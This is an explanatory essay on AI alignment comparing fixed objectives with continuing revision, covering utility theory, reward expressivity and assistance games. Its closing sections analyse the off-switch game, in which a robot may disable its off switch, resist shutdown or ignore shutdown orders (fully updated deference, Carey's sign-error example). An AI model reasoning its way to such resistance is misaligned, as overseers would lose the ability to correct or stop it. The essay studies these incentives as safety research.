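# Fixed objectives and continuing processes as models of AI alignment

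## What a fixed objective is and what a process is

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act according to what people intend or value. Researchers disagree about what would solve it. On one model, a system is aligned when it pursues the right objective, which its designers set once, either by stating it or by having the system learn it. The process view treats alignment as continuing work in which people and systems keep revising what the system should do, and it holds that no fixed objective can replace that revision. Several positions lie between the two.

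### Wiener's warning and the standard model

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gave the classic statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener made the same point about a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

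Wiener's warning applies to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. Anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People can heed the warning by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to interfere, and much of the later dispute is over how far either will go without the other. Wiener did not think interference was easy. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles, though healthy, send back no signals about their position. An off switch is similarly of little use if the operator doesn't find out in time that the machine should be stopped.

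In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner looks for the shortest path to a destination, and a game-playing program looks for moves that win. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, and he finds the same pattern in control theory, statistics and economics. In his description the objective is both fixed and known to the machine. These properties are separate, because an objective can stay the same while the machine is uncertain what the objective is. Russell's own proposal, which a later section takes up, depends on that possibility.

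### The vocabulary, applied to a feed of posts

A system that ranks social media posts illustrates most of the terms. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the platform X fills its "For You" feed with the posts that an AI model scores highest. The model uses a user's past behaviour to predict how that user will respond, and the scoring is designed to increase positive responses such as likes and reduce negative ones such as blocks.

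The scoring rule is an objective function: a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number, which the system tries to make as high as possible. A reward function is an objective function that developers use in training, and it scores situations and actions step by step. Suppose a feed earns 1 point for every like and loses 5 for every block. Over a series of steps it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the usual aim is to make the expected value of

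r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ close to 0, only the next like matters. With γ close to 1, the feed does well to show a post today that brings in many likes next month.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A feed's policy chooses which post to show a person next, based on that person's history. Two feeds can have the same objective but follow different policies, and one policy may score higher than the other.

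A utility function represents an agent's preferences as numbers. If a user would rather read news about friends than sport, and sport than quarrels, friends get the highest number and quarrels the lowest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent that meets the conditions can be viewed as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The objective function that drives the feed may not match the user's utility function.

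The principal is the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. A feed's principal is not obvious, since the user reads the feed and the company earns money from it. The 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the companies' goal as keeping users entertained, so that they stay longer and see more advertisements. That goal is too general to determine which post to show to whom at a given moment, so companies give the system a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what its principals want. Feeds mostly use engagement, which covers clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users state.

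Researchers can measure how far a proxy is from the preference it stands for. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and compared the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the tweets vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. The researchers then built a third feed using a different proxy, the tweets that each user said they valued most. This feed contained less hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they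 already agreed with.

### How training produces an objective

Developers use training to produce a scoring rule for a chatbot's answers, rather than writing the rule by hand. Two training methods are widely used.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer and give each a score. They then adjust the language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that its answers score higher. Spizzirri (2026), who criticises the method in *The Specification Trap*, says the objective is frozen between these last two steps, when developers stop changing the reward model and start using it as a target. By then, the reward model has combined the judgements of many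 people, who may disagree, into a single score. Developers can collect new comparisons and train again, but each round produces another fixed target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, mentions a variant, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In this variant, the recorded comparisons replace the frozen score as the fixed target.

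In training on written principles, best known as Constitutional AI, developers write down principles, and the model criticises and revises its own draft answers in light of them. The resulting revisions and judgements become training material. The principles are stated in words, without numerical priorities, and the text may not specify which principle prevails when a request brings two of them, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into conflict. The model learns how to resolve such conflicts from the training examples. The objective becomes fixed when developers settle the text and generate the training material from it. They can amend the text later, but under this method an amendment affects the model's weights only through another round of training.

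With either method, "the system's objective" can mean the target developers used in training or whatever the finished system in fact pursues. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, warns against equating the two. He points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. A fixed training objective therefore does not by itself show that the trained system has that objective, or any single objective.

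### What people wanted and what they want

Someone who orders "the soup of the day" may mean the lentil soup that was on the board this morning, or whatever soup is on the board when the order reaches the kitchen. Philosophers call the first reading de re ("of the thing") and the second de dicto ("of what is said"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* cautions that the terms have meant different things to different people, and this is also true in work on alignment.

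Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He intends this de dicto, which separates motive from knowledge. His example is an assistant who goes to buy apples, believing that the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant counts as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. Christiano's contrast concerns false beliefs and would arise even if nobody ever changed their mind.

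Other writers apply the distinction to changes over time. Suppose people want AI to promote welfare, and when developers train a system, people understand welfare as comfort and freedom from pain. A generation later, they also include what Aristotle called flourishing, the exercise of one's abilities in a life that goes well as a whole. A system aligned de re keeps promoting comfort and freedom from pain, because that is what people wanted when developers trained it. A system aligned de dicto promotes flourishing too, because "what people want" now includes it.

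The de dicto reading does not settle whose wants count, or whether wants include passing impulses. Großmann lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as rival candidates for what a system should follow, a division he takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Serving people de dicto is also compatible with a fixed objective. The rule "Do whatever people want at the time of acting" can stay the same while the actions it requires change.

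### Four things that can be fixed or can change

The labels "static" and "dynamic" are therefore too coarse. Spizzirri distinguishes four respects in which a system can be closed, meaning that revision has stopped in that respect. The right-hand column applies his definitions to a feed.

| Kind of closure | What has stopped changing | In a feed of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter closure | The model's weights, once the system is in use | The model predicts likes in December exactly as it did in January |
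| Objective closure | The score or signal that the system optimises, which does not respond to the system's own operation | A like counts as success, whatever the feed does to its readers |
| Oversight closure | Human monitoring and correction, which ends or becomes a formality | Nobody with the power to alter the feed looks at what it shows |
| Conceptual closure | The categories through which the system interprets values | "Hostile post" covers only the forms of hostility found in the training data |

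Spizzirri defines a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both closed, even if its weights keep changing. He holds that current alignment methods show all four kinds of closure. This is questionable for oversight. Großmann, who is not optimistic about monitoring, describes guardrails that inspect prompts, outputs and actions while a system is in use, and automated monitors that pass suspicious behaviour to human reviewers. Oversight comes in degrees, and a company may watch for break-ins without checking whether its idea of a helpful answer is still right.

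Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps updating its weights while its training target stays fixed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Monolith*, 2022) built it because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next, while ordinary systems finish training before they serve recommendations. Monolith records user actions such as clicks and likes, joins each one to data about the user and the item, and trains on the result as it arrives. Every few minutes, it sends the most recently changed parameters to the live service. Few systems in use update their weights more often, but the training signal is still the click or the like, and no step checks whether clicks are the right thing to predict.

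Wiener described an early example of this pattern, draughts-playing machines that used the record of their past games to adjust the weight they gave each factor in a position. After 10 to 20 hours, the machines could beat the person who had programmed them. Their list of factors and the aim of winning stayed the same.

The objective can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement. Suppose that a platform freezes the model that makes such predictions, and that a panel of users reviews the feed once a month and decides how much a predicted reply should count relative to a predicted like. Over a year the model's weights do not change, but the objective may change twelve times, and the panel exercises real oversight. The concepts remain closed, since the panel can express its wishes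 only in terms of those ten kinds of engagement. Whether the objective is "fixed" depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Spizzirri calls such a schedule "periodic re-closure". The feed optimises a fixed target between meetings, and each meeting replaces that target with a newer one. Someone who counts the panel as part of the system could reply that the system never stopped revising its objective.

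### The claims in dispute

Supporters of a fixed objective claim that people can state or learn a target well enough for a system to pursue it safely, and that nobody can tell success from failure without a settled target. Großmann supports the second claim, though he doubts that alignment is solvable at all. He wants developers to judge alignment against a target chosen beforehand, because otherwise almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards. He also denies that human values supply a unique, static target, since they conflict, differ between people, and may change under the influence of AI.

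Advocates of the process model argue that the problem with a fixed objective is that it is closed. Spizzirri thinks a closed specification is often adequate for bounded tasks under outside monitoring. He applies the criticism to autonomous systems whose operation changes the world their designers wrote the specification for. For these systems, he proposes a specification that is continuously revised, including its concepts, through the system's dealings with people. He grants that nobody yet knows whether such a specification can be built.

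Russell agrees that people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly. But he would still give the machine a single objective, to satisfy human preferences, and make it uncertain about what those preferences are. Spizzirri counts this approach as closed too, because it relies on the assumption that human preferences take the form of a utility function.

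## The case for a fixed objective

Defenders of a fixed objective can start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result about utility functions. If a person's preferences meet the result's conditions, a machine that maximises the person's expected utility will choose what the person would choose, given the same estimate of the odds. Researchers in reinforcement learning similarly claim that a designer can turn any goal into a reward function. Much of the debate is about whether the conditions behind these two claims are reasonable.

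### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so almost any real decision involves one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four axioms, or conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A. It may like them equally.
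- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery C into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

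An agent satisfies all four if and only if it has a utility function u with two properties. The agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(lottery) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Continuity provides a way to measure these utilities. Suppose a commuter prefers a seat on the train to standing, and standing to walking home. We can assign the seat a utility of 1 and the walk a utility of 0. If the commuter is indifferent between standing and a gamble with a 70% chance of a seat and a 30% chance of walking, then standing has a utility of 0.7. We can now work out the commuter's preferences between options they have never considered. An even chance of sitting or standing has a utility of 0.85, so the commuter should prefer it to an 80% chance of a seat and a 20% chance of walking, which has a utility of 0.8. Only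 the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean 4, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, and confirmed that the scale exists and is unique in this sense. The mathematics doesn't limit what the agent can care about, since an outcome can include whether someone kept a promise or whether a decision was fair. Why anyone's preferences should obey the axioms is still an open question.

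### Money pumps and the trouble with completeness

The usual argument for the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor in 1955 whose dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

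Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics dispute both steps of this reasoning. They question whether cyclic preferences expose a person to exploitation and whether exploitation would prove that person irrational. One objection to the first step is that a professor who knew what offers were coming could take C and refuse the rest.

Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers. The dean first offers to end the matter immediately by letting the professor keep A for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses again, C. Refusing all three offers leaves the professor with A for free. A professor with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, at which the professor would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice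 between B for free and A for $20. If having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to the professor, the professor pays $20 to keep a contract that was available for free.

Completeness is harder to defend. Someone offered an apple or an orange may have no preference between them and yet not be indifferent. Bruising the apple slightly would make an indifferent person prefer the orange, but a person who cannot compare the two may remain undecided. That person could swap a sound apple for the orange, then the orange for a bruised apple, and end up worse off than if they had kept the sound apple, even though they never traded for something they liked less than what they held. But they don't have to make the second swap, and they can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than what they have already given up.

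Gustafsson rejects that rule, arguing that the sound apple is gone and only the options still available should matter. Using this principle and several others, he constructs a sequence of offers in which a person with gaps in their preferences has to pay for something they could have had for free. A reader who thinks that past choices may properly guide later ones can reject the principle, and without it the argument for completeness fails. The essay *there are no coherence theorems*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent must either follow the axioms or pursue a strategy worse than another available to it.

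Losing completeness would also weaken the case for other axioms. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity, unlike his argument against cycles, assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes transitivity. For continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. Decision theorists also have alternatives to assuming completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without it in 1962, and that the philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable at all, a doubt that value pluralists extend to human values generally.

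A person may be unable to avoid the problem, but a designer can do so by deciding how the machine should rank any two outcomes. The machine's preferences will then be complete. However, where the people it serves had no preference, the ranking reflects the designer's decision, not theirs.

### Sutton's reward hypothesis

A utility function scores whole courses of events, while training by reward needs a score for each step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that scores for each step are enough to express any goal. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the hypothesis was originally a way to organise thinking about goals, and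 that many of the field's best-known results grew out of it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and a reward follows easily. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far:

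r(step, history) = u(history + step) − u(history)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require a complete memory of that history, which perhaps no real agent or observer has. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The preference between them may become weaker, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it must not reverse. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r such that

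u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. Here γ is the discount factor again, except that it can differ from one step to the next.

The fifth axiom is easy to break. Suppose the owner of a household robot generally prefers tea to coffee. If the history begins with the owner asking for coffee, the preference reverses, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. A Markov reward can express what the owner wants only if the robot's observation when it serves the drink includes the request.

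Other reasonable goals violate the earlier axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose expected accident rate stays below a limit. Driving style A is slow and within the limit, and style B is fast and slightly over it, so the company prefers A. If the company mixes each style half and half with a third, very cautious one, both mixtures fall within the limit, and it prefers the mixture containing B because it is faster. The independence axiom rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that hard limits can also violate continuity. A defender of the axioms would tell the company to replace the limit with a price on accidents, but many safety engineers would keep the limit.

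Bowling and colleagues identify the preferences for which the hypothesis holds, and say they have neither confirmed nor refuted it. Their result also covers the usual situation in alignment, where a designer has the preferences and a separate machine receives the rewards.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of policies that the designer finds acceptable. A reward function expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible total reward and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that for some tasks no Markov reward function does this. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position.

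An example with two states shows why. A reception robot greets visitors in English or French, in the morning and in the afternoon. The management accepts either language as long as the robot uses the same one in both shifts. Morning and afternoon alternate whatever the robot does. Let m_E and m_F be the expected discounted reward from all the mornings if the robot greets in English or French, respectively, and let a_E and a_F be the corresponding totals for the afternoons.

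| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Yes | m_E + a_E |
| French | French | Yes | m_F + a_F |
| English | French | No | m_E + a_F |
| French | English | No | m_F + a_E |

The two acceptable totals add up to m_E + m_F + a_E + a_F, and so do the two unacceptable totals. For both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, the acceptable totals would need a larger sum, which no choice of rewards can produce. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes all four optimal. The argument assumes that the robot can't affect how often each shift occurs. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the acceptable policies choose a different action in each state.

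The problem disappears if the state also records the language of the previous greeting. The designer can then give 1 point for every greeting that matches the one before. A consistent robot earns a point at every step after the first, and a robot that switches languages between shifts earns nothing.

This reply has two drawbacks. The designer has to know which part of the past matters, and memory multiplies the number of states. Remembering one greeting doubles it, and remembering the last 20 multiplies it by 2²⁰, or about a million. The robot then has far more situations to learn about and meets each less often. Abel and colleagues cite this growth in states as one reason to study Markov rewards.

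*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also provides algorithms that take an environment and a task and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. A shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggests using the algorithms to detect when a description of the state leaves out something the task needs. The experiments used randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies as tasks, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases like the reception robot.

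Another of their theorems is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to fix an objective in advance. It shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to choose the right reward, even with a perfectly clear idea of the task.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

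The designer could settle for rewarding English. The robot would then greet everyone in English, which is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any one deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. But a reward for English ranks consistent French last, below both policies that mix languages. This matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Skalse and Abate therefore ask when a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies, and they examine three kinds of goal for which it usually cannot.

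When a designer has several objectives, a single reward works only if the designer wants a weighted sum of them. A hospital might want to judge a scheduling system by how it treats the worst-served group of patients, or to put safety first and compare speed only among equally safe schedules. Except in trivial cases, no weighted sum ranks schedules in either of these ways.

Risk is a more surprising gap in what Markov rewards can express, because utility theory handles it well. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows captures this caution. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot do the same across all possible histories, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. The sensible choice may depend on how many points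 the agent already has, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account. A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment that the designer knows in detail, but it may not work in others.

Their last category is goals about what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". An agent can satisfy this without going back. For any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but the designer has to work out which states allow a return. No single reward gives the right ranking in every environment. Wiener's wish that people keep the ability to interfere with a machine is also about what they could do, whether or not they do it.

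All of these limits apply to Markov rewards, but a fixed objective need not be one. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for each kind of goal. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several reward signals together can single out any set of deterministic policies. The reception robot needs only two scores. The first gives it a point for French in the morning and a point for English in the afternoon. The second gives it a point for English in the morning and a point for French in the afternoon. A consistent day earns 1 point on each score, while a mixed day earns 2 on one and 0 on the other. Maximizing the lower score therefore selects the two acceptable policies out of the four.

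That instruction never changes and assigns each policy a number, so it is a fixed objective function. But using it means giving up the standard training methods. Most systems that learn a reward from people also assume that one Markov reward fits the data, which Skalse and Abate warn will often be wrong.

### How a fixed objective can refer to change

A fixed rule can depend on the time, as "Keep the house at 20 degrees by day and 16 at night" does. It can also depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer attaches rewards to formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. An algorithm, rather than the designer, then works out what the robot must remember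 and adds it to the state.

People's current wishes can enter the rule in the same way. With the monthly panel described earlier, the score of a post in the feed might be

w₁(t)q₁ + w₂(t)q₂ + … + w₁₀(t)q₁₀

where the q's are the predicted levels of the ten kinds of engagement and the w's are the weights from the panel's latest vote. The weights change every month, but the formula doesn't. A defender can treat the vote as information about the situation, like the time of day. The formula still settles in advance who votes, what they vote on and how their votes combine. It also makes the panel's wishes something that the system might influence, a problem with a section of its own below.

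This reply becomes empty if an objective may depend on anything at all, because one can then describe any behaviour as a success by awarding a point for whatever the machine did. Some writers hold that every process has an objective of some kind. That is not enough for the case for a fixed objective, which requires people to decide, before the machine acts, how to calculate the score.

### What a fixed objective buys

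When designers fix an objective, others can examine and criticise it before the system does any harm. This is easiest with a written rule. A learned reward model consists of millions or billions of weights that nobody can read as a statement of aims. People can still test it by giving it any two answers and seeing which one scores higher.

A fixed objective also makes systems comparable. If J(π) is the expected total score of policy π, one system is better than another, by that objective, when its J is higher. Two companies could run their systems on the same tasks and agree on which scored higher, even if they disagreed about how to build such systems. If the objective changed between the two runs, a higher score might reflect only that change.

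Defenders also gain a definition of error. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, π*:

regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

Changing the zero point of the scale doesn't change any regret, and changing the unit multiplies every regret by the same factor, so it is meaningful to say one system's regret is twice another's. In a complex environment nobody knows J(π*), so developers have to compare a system with the best policy they have found.

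Low regret shows only that a system does well by the objective it was given. That objective may be a poor proxy for what the principal wants, as engagement was for the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit. If the principal's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this mismatch is measurable too, at least in theory. Suppose the policy that scores highest on the proxy has a utility of 0.6 for the principal, and the best available policy has a utility of 0.9. The loss from using the proxy is 0.3. If the principal cannot compare some outcomes, no single utility function represents their preferences, and the size of the loss may be undefined.

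## A fixed objective that the system does not yet know

A designer who gives a system a proxy objective has to get that objective right before the system starts. Several proposals avoid this by giving the system an objective that it does not know at first and must learn from people. The objective stays fixed while the system's estimate of it changes.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an assistance game. Russell was one of the colleagues, and this is his proposal mentioned earlier. The game has two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same environment. A parameter θ (theta) describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, a list of the possible values of θ and how probable each one is. At each step both players choose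 an action, and both earn the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The robot can't look up its score, so it has to work out θ from what the person does. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. In the paper's words, the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human".

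Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, the person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, the robot infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method of inferring a reward from behaviour, rules out this kind of teaching because it assumes that people act as if no robot were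 watching.

A person's behaviour may not reveal their goal unless they are trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal under two goals, seeing it leaves the robot unsure which goal the person has, however rational the person is. Suppose a visitor either prefers tea or is equally happy with tea or coffee, and the robot considers both equally likely. When the robot sees the visitor take tea, the probability that they prefer tea rises to only two-thirds.

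### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), uses a smaller game to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

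Suppose the robot believes U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. If the robot waits, a person who knows U and decides correctly will allow the action only when U is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and the action is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 is the 40% chance that the person stops a harmful action, multiplied by the average loss of 20 that this avoids.

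Waiting is worthwhile because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to protect the switch.

People also make mistakes. If a person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U, waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 15.4, and above about 31% the robot does better by acting at once. The robot also gains less from waiting as it grows more certain. The table shows this by keeping the average value of U at 10 and narrowing its range.

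| Robot's belief about U | Acting at once | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10 | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

In the last row the robot is sure that the action does no harm, so the person's decision can only make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model error more realistically, by assuming that the person errs more often when little is at stake. If that person is wrong 27% of the time when U is 20 and 5% of the time when U is 60, waiting in the first row is worth about 13.7.

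In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerated doubt gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Others have tested how far the result depends on the details. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. They also extend the analysis to people who cannot compare some of their options, a case the completeness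 axiom rules out.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, bases an objection called the problem of fully updated deference on this possibility.

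In the numerical example, suppose the robot can disable the switch, study the person until it knows U, and then act only if U is positive. This is worth 18 minus the utility lost to the study. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 15.4, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if that loss is less than 2.6. The person loses nothing if the robot learns what they want, but there is a danger that its way of learning leads it to something other than what the person wants.

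Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a system that doesn't know whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to the off switch. The system rules out blue, but can't tell which of the other two is right. If it has to guess, it may do better to shut down and let people pursue what they want. But it can also resist shutdown, find out that people like red, and fill the universe with red paperclips.

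According to the LessWrong article *updated deference*, a system that foresees this outcome has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. One repair the article considers is to make the system believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about its true target, but the system would then have no reason to heed a person trying to shut it down. Another is to leave the system with doubts that no evidence can settle. It would then learn what it could and maximise the average of the remaining possibilities, just as if it had been certain of that average all along.

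Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an ordinary programming error can have the same effect. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign where the minus should be. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one in either case. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0. In 5% of games the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers their expected value by 2.5. They gain at most 2 in any other game, so their expected value is negative whatever orders they give.

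The theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume that the robot interprets the evidence correctly. Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problem. For example, if the prior probability of θ = 1 is zero, no evidence can raise it, and the robot will keep expecting a value of 2 from an action that may be worth −50.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can expect a total of 0.9, because the robot works properly in 90% of games and earns 1 in each. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person can give the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it do so even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown fails if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no reason to remove.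 He thinks an assistance game could include one, but he doesn't construct it.

In replies to Yudkowsky quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argues that the system in the paperclip story can want only office supplies because someone assigned every other human wish a prior probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would never be certain of something false, and while in doubt it would ask permission and act cautiously. Russell sees no problem if the system insists only on continuing to observe and observing is certain to be harmless. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the system again has a reason to let people decide. He adds that a system whose target delivers 99.9% of the possible benefit would still probably serve people far better than their own unaided efforts.

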